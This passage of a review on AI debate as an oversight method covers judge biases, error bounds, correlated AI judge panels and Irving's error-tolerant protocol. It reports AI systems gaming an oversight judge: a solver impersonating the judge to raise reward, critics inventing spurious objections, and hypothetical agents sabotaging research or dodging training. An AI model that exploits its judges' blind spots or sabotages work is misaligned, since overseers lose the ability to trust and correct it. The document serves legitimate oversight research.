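On the other hand, nobody trained the debaters to win. Liu and colleagues told them which tricks to use, whereas a trained debater could discover tricks that work better on a particular judge. The opponent also never responded to the manipulation, so training could produce an effect larger or smaller than 8.6 points.

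### AI judges' reactions to style

AI judges have shared biases too, and cheap judges may have more of them. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven ordinary language models and eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The judges chose the better of two answers. The researchers then changed something that shouldn't affect the choice, such as the order of the answers or a claim that most people preferred one.

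All eight typed decision models showed a bias in at least three of the twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight also changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places, which the language models from 2026 rarely did.

These tests changed one answer at a time, so they also measure how susceptible a judge is to each cue. A bias's effect on a debate would depend on the cue. Both debaters can avoid an emotional tone, which would make that bias harmless. Both can also claim that most people agree with them, but these claims would cancel out only if the judge gave them equal weight.

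Most of the changes were to verdicts the judge had been unsure about, as expected from the evidence-gap condition. Calibrated probabilities didn't protect a judge from bias. A panel of different judges might not either, because the same questions misled both kinds of model.

### Training against a fixed judge

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, debaters discovered the judge's weaknesses through training, without anyone telling them what to look for. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

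The researchers first trained a solver alone. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver received the average as its reward. Averaging reduced random error but not the judge's systematic errors, which the solver learned to exploit. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to write comments as if it were the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution. The judge's own replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

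Adding a trained critic prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts remained closely related to whether the solutions were correct, and the solver stopped impersonating the judge. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver rewarded directly for correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, while it declined without a critic. This stability matters more than the higher peak because, on questions with no known answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

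This success depended on the word limit, which kept the critic from winning just by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment in which the solver became more accurate even as its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Their results support the distinction between protecting true answers and protecting honest methods. In one test, they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver became about as accurate as one with ordinary instructions, presumably because correct solutions were easier to defend. They also told a critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge believed it, but the solver's accuracy still improved.

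The judge's weaknesses were also easy to exploit on new questions. When the researchers rewarded the solver for correct answers, it earned much less on unfamiliar problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller when the judge set the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same tricks work on a judge across many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A shared bias is therefore useful to a debater, which has to learn the trick only once.

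A debater can identify the correct answer and still struggle to convince the judge of it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly. Another critic, rewarded for classifying the solutions itself, learned to do so reasonably well, so a lack of ability probably didn't explain the first critic's slow progress. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

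### How much the critic needs to adapt

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used a cheaper substitute for training. It generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, and had a weaker AI judge estimate how likely each solution was to win. It could then imitate a better-trained solver by taking several solutions and keeping the one most likely to win, and a better-trained critic by keeping the most damaging of several criticisms.

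On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone increased the solver's chance of winning but reduced its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the solver reply improved accuracy further. On visual puzzles, selection with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so the judge's weaknesses mattered less there. On formal mathematical proofs, a reply made the solver more likely to win but less accurate.

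Choosing better criticisms made no measurable difference overall, which seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that critics that weren't trained alongside the solver were no more helpful than having no critic. The methods may explain this conflict. Arcadia Alignment selected among ready-made solutions to 28 questions, so its solver couldn't develop a habit that worked across questions. In real training, a solver has many chances to learn what an unchanging critic misses.

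Both experiments used tasks where researchers could check the answers. Kenton and colleagues could therefore confirm that their word limit stopped the critic from exploiting the judge and didn't make the solver less accurate. If the tasks had been questions of judgment, the researchers could still have noticed that the critic was winning almost every debate, but they couldn't have checked whether the limit had made the verdicts correct.

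## Why a low average error rate does not protect a debate

Experiments mostly report a judge's average accuracy. A judge with excellent average accuracy can still decide against the truth in every debate, because trained debaters influence which of its possible mistakes the judge makes. A limit on the judge's largest error does give a guarantee.

### A guarantee when every verdict is nearly right

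Suppose the judge's verdicts involve some chance, and score each debate by the probability that the judge picks Alice, who defends the truth. The value of the game is then her chance of winning under optimal play. Call it V with an ideal judge and V′ with the actual judge. If the two judges' probabilities differ by at most d on every possible transcript, V′ lies between V − d and V + d. The proof is short:

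1. Any pair of strategies produces some mix of transcripts. Alice's chance of winning is an average over that mix, so replacing the judge changes it by at most d.
2. Alice's best strategy for the ideal judge wins with probability at least V against any Bob, so it wins with probability at least V − d before the actual judge.
3. In the same way, Bob's best strategy for the ideal judge holds Alice to at most V + d.

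Alice therefore still wins more than half the time if her chance of winning before an ideal judge exceeds one half by more than d. If her best strategy for the ideal judge is honest, she can keep using it without knowing anything about the bias. She might do better by exploiting the bias, but this can raise her guaranteed chance of winning by at most 2d.

In the running example of a debate about independent facts, an unbiased judge ended up 82% confident in the truth. If judges pick each answer with probability equal to their confidence in it, V is 0.82 and Alice's margin over 50% is 32 points. A bias of 1 in log-odds can move a probability by at most 24 points, so the bound guarantees her at least 57%, and she gets 62%. A bias of 2 can move a probability by up to 46 points, which is more than her margin, and she falls to 38%.

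The bound covers only the verdict. If the judge also asks questions during the debate, as in the COVID-19 experiment, its bias can also change the transcript.

The limit d has to hold for every possible transcript, however rare. If an ideal judge would certainly pick Alice on some transcript and the actual judge would certainly pick Bob, d is 1. The bound then only places Alice's chance of winning between 0 and 1. The 8.6-point shift in the detective-story experiment can't serve as d because it is an average over many debates, and the shift may have been much larger in some of them.

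A low average error would be enough if the debaters never changed their strategies, because Step 1 also works with the judge's average error over the transcripts that two fixed strategies produce. But training changes the strategies, which changes the average.

### How few wrong verdicts can reverse a result

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns in a 20-move debate, Alice goes first, and each move is a choice between two statements. There are then 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible debates, each ending at a leaf where the judge gives a verdict.

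A winning strategy for Alice needs only one good statement at each of her turns, but it must work against both statements Bob could make at each of his. Bob has ten turns, so her strategy can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, the points where the debate can end, and she must win at all of them. *NAND-Trees, Average Choice Complexity, and Effective Resistance* (Jeffery and Kimmel, 2015) uses the same count for two-player games on trees of this kind.

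A strategy for Bob also leads to 1,024 leaves. Suppose Alice ought to win, but the judge wrongly gives Bob the verdict at every leaf of any one of his strategies. Bob can then win by playing that strategy, whatever Alice does, even if the judge is right about the other 1,047,552 leaves. An error rate of 0.1% is therefore always enough to reverse the result if the errors fall on those leaves. All 1,024 errors are needed only when Alice ought to win at every leaf in the tree. Otherwise, Bob has a strategy that includes at least one leaf where he already wins, so fewer errors are enough.

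An ordinary bias could produce this pattern. Suppose Bob chooses between two statements at each of his ten turns, one more technical than the other, and the judge sides with him whenever he picks the more technical one every time. If Bob chooses at random, this happens in one debate out of 1,024. Once he learns of the bias, he can win every debate this way, and nothing Alice says can prevent it.

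Longer debates can fail with an even smaller share of errors.

| Moves in the debate | Leaves | Leaves in one strategy | Share of all leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |

The third column is always the square root of the second. *The quantum query complexity of certification* (Ambainis, Childs and colleagues, 2009) shows that the smallest set of leaves that settles the result of such a tree has this size whenever the number of moves is even. The rule also holds with more than two choices per move. With ten choices at each of 20 moves, one leaf in ten billion is enough to settle the result.

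Some trees are far more fragile. Suppose Alice ought to win only at the 1,024 leaves of one strategy. She can still win with perfect play, but at each of her ten turns, one of her two choices loses. Jeffery and Kimmel call such a turn a *fault*. If the judge gets one of those 1,024 leaves wrong, the error rate across the whole tree is only about one in a million, but Alice no longer has a winning strategy. Bob can steer towards that leaf and win whether she reaches it or leaves her strategy to avoid it.

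Li and colleagues describe an argument with the same weakness. Alice claims that a modelling assumption is justified because 50 of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. If the judge wrongly rejects one of the 50, the majority disappears. If 66 papers supported the assumption, the judge would have to wrongly reject 17 of them to remove the majority. Their protocol lets Bob win by showing that an argument is as delicate as the one with 50 papers.

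The position of the errors can matter far more than their number. Take the tree in which Alice ought to win everywhere, and suppose the judge is wrong at 20% of the leaves, scattered at random. Bob makes the last move, and he has at least one wrong verdict to choose from 36% of the time. But Alice moves just before him, and she loses only if both of her options lead to such a position, which happens 13% of the time (0.36 squared). Each earlier pair of moves lowers her risk of losing further, to 6%, then 1.3%, then 0.07%, and it is negligible by the start of the debate.

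So a judge who is wrong at 20% of the leaves can be harmless, while one who is wrong at only 0.1% can do harm. In the fragile tree, errors placed at random on 0.1% of the leaves would hit at least one of Alice's 1,024 leaves about 64% of the time. Nobody has shown which of these trees real debates resemble. But systematic errors are unlikely to be randomly placed, since by definition they recur on the same kinds of question and argument.

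### When the verdict depends on one small check

Theorists have also worked to reduce how much the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read from the question and the debate to reach the correct verdict. For every problem that debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of n, the length of the question in bits. The converse is also true, so any problem that needs so few bits is one that debate can decide efficiently. (The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which adds to PSPACE some fixed advice that depends only on the question's length.)

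The proof applies the gate check from the first section, a form of cross-examination, to the judge's own procedure, written as a circuit of m logic gates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes down what every gate would output, and Bob points to the one he disputes. If Alice's own outputs end in a verdict against her, he can point to that verdict instead. The judge checks only what Bob points to.

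If the procedure should end in a verdict for Bob but Alice writes down a verdict for herself, at least one gate must be wrong, and Bob can point to it. If she writes down every output correctly and the verdict is for her, he has nothing to point to. The judge reads log₂ m bits to locate one of the m gates and three more to check it, so a procedure with a trillion gates requires about 43 bits. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, every protocol needs at least about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read would save at most about three bits.

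The proof assumes that the judge reads those bits correctly. To see what happens otherwise, suppose a program is safe to install if it is signed and scanned, or if it is reviewed and tested. This rule takes three gates, an AND for each pair and an OR to combine them. The judge's one bias is to believe that every program has been tested.

| | Unsafe program | Safe program |
|---|---|---|
| Signed / scanned | yes / no | yes / yes |
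| Reviewed / tested | yes / no | yes / no |
| Alice's output for "reviewed and tested" | yes (false) | no (true) |
| Winner before an accurate judge, if Bob disputes that output | Bob | Alice |
| Winner before the biased judge | Alice | Bob |

In the first case, Alice claims that an unsafe program is safe, and Bob finds her false step. The judge sees two "yes" inputs and a "yes" output, and rules for Alice. In the second case, the program is safe and Alice has been honest throughout, but the same misreading leads the judge to think she has made a logical error and rule against her. She could have won by falsely writing that the program was reviewed and tested.

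In a circuit with a million gates, the judge could be right about all but one, and Bob could still point to that one in every debate. The judge's accuracy on the other 999,999 wouldn't help an honest Alice, because the judge would never check them.

Random misreadings are much less of a problem. If the judge misreads each bit independently 1% of the time, a check of 23 bits contains at least one mistake about 21% of the time. Reading every bit three times and taking the majority reduces this to 0.7%. A short check also leaves more time to be careful. A team of specialists could spend a day on one disputed step, but not on each of a million steps. That would correct some biases, such as those from haste or ignorance, but not a mistake the specialists share.

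Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the judge would need to read if the protocol also had to consult people about their values. Their theorem doesn't specify how often those people could be wrong.

### Which questions the error rate describes

An error rate is an average over some set of questions. In UK AISI's post on dodging systematic human errors, Irving distinguishes two sets. The *natural distribution* consists of the questions people normally receive, in their usual proportions. The *induced distribution* consists of the questions that reach the judge at the leaves once the debaters have learned to play well. Debaters might concentrate on strange questions that people rarely encounter and mostly get wrong, so Irving concludes that a low error rate on the natural distribution isn't enough for safety.

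The prime-counting judge is an extreme case. Testing it on randomly chosen numbers from 1 to 100 would show an error rate of 3%, and an untrained Bob beats a truthful Alice about that often. Once Bob learns the judge's rule, the error rate on the questions that decide the debate is 100%, although the judge hasn't changed.

If the judge is wrong on a share ε of natural questions, and no question comes up more than k times as often in trained debates as it does naturally, the error rate in trained debates is at most k × ε. With a natural error rate of 1%, debaters who make no question more than 10 times as common can raise the error rate to at most 10%, but those who make some questions 100 times as common could raise it to 100%. In the 20-move example, the technical Bob made his favourite debates 1,024 times as common as they were under random play.

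Designers can sample the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording the questions that reach the judge, whereas Irving notes that they may not know the natural distribution at all. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on these questions without knowing the correct answers. The reply was that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, and can compare the judge's answers with those. This comparison detects only the mistakes that the extra effort corrects. Designers would also have to repeat the measurement as training continued, because the debaters would keep changing the questions.

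The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows how quickly such a change can happen. When they trained a solver without a critic, the share of its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic rose to about 90% by the time training was 30% complete. A test of the judge on ordinary solutions before training would have included few or no examples of this trick.

Training doesn't always lead to the judge's worst mistakes, since adding a trained critic with a word limit prevented most of this. Kenton and colleagues also found that a judge's initial accuracy poorly predicted how well training would go. When they weakened the judge but gave the solver a right of reply, the judge's verdicts started out less accurate than the standard judge's but deteriorated at a similar rate, and the solver ended up almost as accurate as the one trained with the standard judge. They suggest that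 the rate of deterioration may matter more than initial accuracy.

### Why adding judges removes only random error

Adding more judges can correct for independent mistakes. The *Condorcet jury theorem*, from 1785, shows that if each judge is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's error rate falls toward zero as the panel grows.

If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong as often as each of them. Real panels are likely to fall between this case and fully independent errors. The table compares panels whose members are each wrong 20% of the time. In the partly shared case, 5% of questions mislead every judge, and each judge also errs independently on about 16% of the remaining questions.

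| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, partly shared errors | Majority wrong, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 11.4% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 5.3% | 20% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 20% |

Voting removes the judges' independent errors but not their errors on the 5% of questions that mislead all of them. With trained debaters, even a 5% error rate is too optimistic. If the debaters can steer every debate to those questions, a panel of any size will always be wrong.

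Brown-Cohen and colleagues use majority voting in one of their proofs to replace a judge who chooses what to read at random with one who doesn't. They require the random judge to be right with probability at least two thirds on every transcript in which at least one debater is honest. Averaging two thirds across those transcripts wouldn't be enough. Voting works in their proof because the errors come only from the judge's random choices.

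AI judges share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72% of 1,000 questions, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses predicted about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while the simulation predicted fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time rather than the predicted 99.99%.

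Kohli converts this overlap into a number of *effective votes*, meaning how many independent judges would carry as much information:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Giving the more accurate models more weight didn't solve the problem either. The best weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers.

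Some of these errors may be legitimate disagreements. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many questions on which the annotators disagreed.

Better judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been with independent errors. Using models from different companies didn't help much, because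 errors across the six leading models in the study were about as correlated between companies as within one.

Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent but didn't always improve the verdicts. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five smaller ones, and the resulting panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate they tried.

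The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting method. For debate, those examples would have to resemble the questions that trained debaters bring to the panel. Neither study involved a model trained to mislead the judges. If a debater could steer every debate to questions like the 51 that all of Kohli's models got wrong, the panel would be unanimous and wrong every time.

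## A protocol that tolerates a limited share of wrong judgments

If adding judges can't remove a shared mistake, designers can try to change the rules so that no winning argument depends on just a few judgments. Irving proposed such a rule in May 2025 because systematic human error was a weak point in UK AISI's safety case for debate.

### What the safety case needs from the judge

The safety case concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. UK AISI argues that this is safe in four steps:

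1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low in use, because debates keep judging the agent's work and the developers keep retraining it on the verdicts.
4. An agent that is wrong this rarely can't cause unacceptable harm, because sabotage would take many bad actions in a single run.

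UK AISI doesn't think current techniques can make this a strong argument. For example, training might never reach an equilibrium if a model avoids trying some arguments to keep training from reinforcing them. A biased judge threatens the second step, because the debaters may then be wrong at equilibrium. UK AISI expects random errors in human judgments to cancel out during training, so it asks only for a limit on systematic error.

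Errors that share a cause also weaken the later safeguards. Before anyone uses the agent's paper, a checking model debates it several times, and the developers accept it only if it passes every debate. Suppose a false paper has a one-in-ten chance of passing each debate. If the errors are independent, only one false paper in 100,000 passes five debates. But if the same tenth of false papers convinces every judge, 10% of false papers pass, however many debates the developers hold.

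The limit on bad actions has a similar weakness. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. But if the judge has a blind spot for one kind of project, the agent might take about 500 bad actions in one run out of 50 and none in the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but the chance of 30 or more bad actions in a run is now one in 50.

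Such patterns are plausible, since UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, describes human judges' biases as highly correlated over time and between judges. The safety case therefore needs either a full computation that avoids these biases or a debate protocol that can withstand some of them. Irving has suggested that the protocol might handle part of the problem.

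### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* starts with a computation that would be safe if the judge made no mistakes, or only random ones. The paper then assumes that the judge is systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution. Nobody has to know which questions these are. Designers can deal with known mistakes in other ways.

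Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, as before, but Bob gains a new power. He chooses a *classifier*, which sorts every possible question into those he rejects and those he leaves alone. Two rules govern it:

- **Rewriting:** whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
- **Limit:** the classifier may reject at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution.

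If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of errors of this size.

This restores soundness. If the judge's mistakes make a false claim look true, Bob can reject exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and supply the correct answers, because those questions make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. The debate then proceeds as if the judge had made no systematic mistakes, and Bob wins.

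For example, suppose Alice's argument rests on five sub-claims, the judge accepts all five, and each judgment makes up 2% of the distribution. If ε is 5%, Bob can overturn two of these judgments (4%) but not three (6%). If Alice needs all five sub-claims, Bob can defeat her by overturning one judgment. If she needs only a majority, she still has three after he overturns two, and she wins.

The outcome of the majority argument also depends on the judge's mistakes. In the table, Alice's claim is true if at least three of the five sub-claims are true.

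| True sub-claims | Judge's mistakes | Sub-claims the judge accepts | Left after Bob's rewrites | Winner | Correct result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 5 | 3 | Alice | Yes |
| 5 | Rejects 1 true one | 4 | 2 | Bob | No |
| 4 | None | 4 | 2 | Bob | No |
| 2 | Accepts 2 false ones | 4 | 2 | Bob | Yes |
| 2 | Accepts 3 false ones | 5 | 3 | Alice | No |

In the last row, the judge is wrong on 6% of the distribution. This breaks Irving's assumption, and a false claim wins.

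### True claims that Alice can no longer defend

The rule improves the protocol's soundness but makes it less complete. In the second and third rows, Alice's claim is true, but she loses because her argument isn't robust enough.

The judge's mistakes and Bob's rewrites can also add up. If the judge wrongly rejects two true sub-claims and Bob overturns two more, Alice has lost four. To be sure of winning, she needs an argument that still holds with twice as many wrong answers as the assumption allows the judge. Taking the majority of nine true sub-claims would be enough here, because five would remain.

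No other set of debate rules could avoid this loss under the same assumption. Suppose the judge accepts four of the five sub-claims. All four may be true, along with Alice's claim, or the judge may have wrongly accepted two of them and her claim may be false. Irving's assumption allows both cases. Optimal play depends on the judge's answers, which are the same in both, so any rules that let Alice win when her claim is true would also let her win when it is false.

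The prime-counting judge wrongly calls 49, 77 and 91 prime, so it counts 28 primes up to 100 instead of 25. If the distribution gives each number from 1 to 100 the same weight and ε is 3%, Bob can change any three of the judge's answers. Alice can't win by claiming that there are exactly 28 primes, or exactly 25, because Bob can make the judge's total different from her claim. But she can win by claiming that the number is between 25 and 31, because three changes can't move the total outside that range. This answer is correct, though less precise than the wrong answer of 28 that the original debate led to.

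Some questions remain undecided. With this judge, Alice can't defend either the claim that the number of primes is odd or the claim that it is even, because Bob can reverse either result by changing one answer. Losing a debate therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. Designers could hold a second debate in which she defends the opposite claim. She can't have a robust argument for both claims, and if she loses both debates, designers can treat the question as unresolved.

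### Cliff, a frozen copy of Bob

Bob's classifier has to cover every question the judge might receive, so he usually can't write it out. A list of decisions for every question of 100 binary digits would have about 10³⁰ entries. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The designers save a copy of Bob in his current state. This copy is Cliff.
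3. They draw sample questions from the distribution and ask Cliff which he would reject, to check that he stays within the limit.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The designers restore Cliff to his saved state after each question. He can't remember earlier questions, so he can't change his policy during the debate to help Bob. Alice and Bob both continue from the saved state, so they can predict what Cliff will reject, and Alice can plan her argument around it.

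The check in step 3 doesn't use the judge's time, because only Cliff has to answer. If the limit is 5% and the sample has 1,000 questions, Cliff would reject about 50 at the limit. If Cliff's rejection rate were 10%, the number would be about 100, and the designers would almost certainly notice.

Saving and restoring a model is practical when the designers control the computer it runs on. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same technique to check a single model's work without a second debater. The procedure returns the model to the same saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. In one test, the computation called a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 experiment up to 67 million times, and the checking procedure needed only about 76 of those calls.

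Their guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the designers don't also restore. Cliff could use the same loophole. With a notes file, for example, he could accept nearly everything during the check and then reject whatever Bob wanted during the debate.

Irving acknowledges a harder problem. Before Alice makes her argument, Cliff must have a policy for every question that might matter. Irving considers building Cliff gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but doesn't know how, because different branches can lead to the same question.

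Suppose one branch depends on questions A and B and another on B and C, with each question making up 2% of the distribution. If the designers divide a 5% limit equally between the branches, Bob can reject one question in each. If he picks B both times, he uses up both allowances but has rejected only 2% of the distribution. To apply the limit correctly, the designers would have to track every such overlap across a huge tree.

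### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters don't have the unlimited computing power that Irving's result assumes. With limited computing power, Bob can use only a classifier with a reasonably compact description. For the prime-counting judge, one such classifier rejects multiples of 7 above 7 that aren't multiples of 2, 3 or 5. Up to 100, it rejects only 49, 77 and 91.

If the judge's mistakes followed no simple pattern, Bob might be unable to describe them, and a false claim that relied on them could win. Systematic errors are more likely to have a compact description because they recur on the same kind of question, but a bias can depend on subtle combinations of wording, subject and context. Irving suspects that a meaningful guarantee would survive with limited debaters, but he isn't confident.

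### Which questions count towards the limit

Irving warns that his protocol is misleading until somebody specifies the distribution of questions. The soundness argument holds only if the limit on Bob's classifier and the assumption about the judge refer to the same distribution. If the judge is wrong on 5% of the questions people normally ask but on 30% of those trained debaters ask, a Bob who may reject only 5% of the debaters' questions can't correct all the mistakes.

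Using the natural distribution for both makes the assumption about the judge more plausible, but it may give Bob too much power. Trained debaters might ask questions so unusual that together they make up less than 5% of the natural distribution. Bob could then reject every question in every debate, so Alice would never win and the protocol would be sound but useless.

If designers use the induced distribution for both, they limit Bob to a small share of the questions that debates actually produce. But they then have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all the questions that trained debaters choose, even though training may lead debaters towards the judge's mistakes.

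Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, gave an example in which Bob has far too much power. A black box replaces the judge and answers the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer this for every program. Alice claims that a program T stops, but she can't prove it without the black box. If the distribution gives every program equal weight, the answers that bear on T are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject all of them and Alice loses.

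The same thing can happen with ordinary questions. In the example with five judgments, Bob can't overturn all of them because each makes up 2% of the distribution, which is a lot for a single question. If the distribution contains a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%, Bob can reject 10,000 of them, more than the 1,024 leaves that a winning strategy for Alice can reach in the 20-move debate from the previous section.

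Irving's reply didn't address the analogy. One possible defence of the rule is that Bob should win in Dai's example. If all anyone knows is that the black box is wrong about some small share of programs, T could be one of them, and Alice has no other evidence. On this view, the rule works correctly, but its assumption is too weak to support many useful conclusions. Stronger assumptions or different rules might let debaters successfully defend more true claims.

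Dai's example depends on Bob choosing his classifier after he sees the question. Dai asked whether Irving meant this, and the steps for creating Cliff suggest he did, since the question comes first. If Bob had to choose beforehand, he couldn't tailor his rejections to T. An honest Bob could still beat every false claim, because the judge makes the same mistakes whatever the debate is about and one classifier could cover them all. But Cliff would have to prepare for every possible debate instead of one. A Bob who cared only about winning might also ignore the judge's mistakes and reject questions that many true arguments depend on.

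Designers could also apply the limit to each computation separately. *How to Avoid Debate* does this by counting wrong answers as a share of the questions asked in one computation. If the same limit applied to Bob, he could overturn at most five judgments in an argument that used 100, however rare those judgments were elsewhere. But designers would have to assume that the judge's mistakes never cluster in a single argument, which a low average error rate over all questions doesn't guarantee.

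Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, called for a much more detailed theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or facing a task beyond their skills, and many of those mistakes are close to random, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. Designers could use such a theory to decide which questions Bob should be free to reject. For example, if they had good evidence that judges don't make mistakes in simple arithmetic, they could forbid Bob to overturn the judges' answers to arithmetic questions. Alice could then win with more true claims, but also with more false ones if the theory were wrong.

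### Setting the limit without knowing the answers

Designers also have to choose ε. False claims can win if it is lower than the judge's real error rate, but if it is too high, Alice loses on true claims that she could safely have defended. Dai asked how experiments could establish the right value when many of the questions have no known answers.

The comparison with more expert teams described in the previous section requires knowing the distribution. Irving suggested another way to choose ε, based on how much useful work the system can still do. Designers would raise ε until the system stopped making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing", but expected it to be available for many safety settings that make a system less capable.

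The five-judgment example shows that this approach doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge accepts all five sub-claims and Alice needs a majority. She wins as long as ε is below 6%, so designers would settle on a value just under that, whether the judge was wrong on 1% of questions or 20%. The point where progress stops depends on how robust Alice's arguments are to Bob's rewrites.

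Still, this approach gives designers as much protection as possible without abandoning the task, and they can increase it by asking for arguments with more independent support. If Alice needed a majority of nine sub-claims to be accepted, each still making up 2% of the distribution, designers could raise ε to just under 10%.

Experiments on judges could make the choice less arbitrary. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of its research agenda, calls for research on systematic human errors from causes such as limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It suggests testing whether judges do better when they have more time, discuss their decisions or get help from weaker AI systems. It also suggests giving more weight to confident judges. That would help only if judges were less confident when biased, and in the detective-story experiment the most confident participants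 were right less than half the time.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's sub-claims is to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol in June 2025 and left protection against systematic human error to future work. UK AISI lists as an open problem whether Bob could also block questions that exploit human bias. Cliff wouldn't fit directly into the protocol because he relies on a form of cross-examination, which it doesn't include. UK AISI also lists the problem of how to add cross-examination without losing the protocol's other advantages.

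## Arguments that stay valid when some parts are misjudged

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving lets Bob overturn a limited share of the judge's answers, so Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when some answers are wrong. Other theorists have required similarly robust arguments in order to stop debaters from winning with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. This requirement also gives some protection from a biased judge, because an argument that holds despite a few false sub-claims also holds despite a few misjudged ones.

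### Flaws that neither debater can find

The PSPACE theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the false part of Alice's argument. Real debaters can't always do this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that in debates between people about physics puzzles, a dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know is flawed although neither knows where the flaw is.

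Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest Alice says it is prime, splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could keep splitting the range until he had factored the number.

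Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could obfuscate every physics question they studied, and they found no reliable way to tell the obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

The method is general. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that it supports their answer, then defend it with more sub-claims of the same kind. Eventually they are either defending something true or relying on so many false assumptions that their answer is easy to support.

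Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In one example by Barnes and Christiano, the two debaters' probabilities at the leaves never differed by more than about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to side with the honest debater, so a bias of one or two percentage points could decide the debate.

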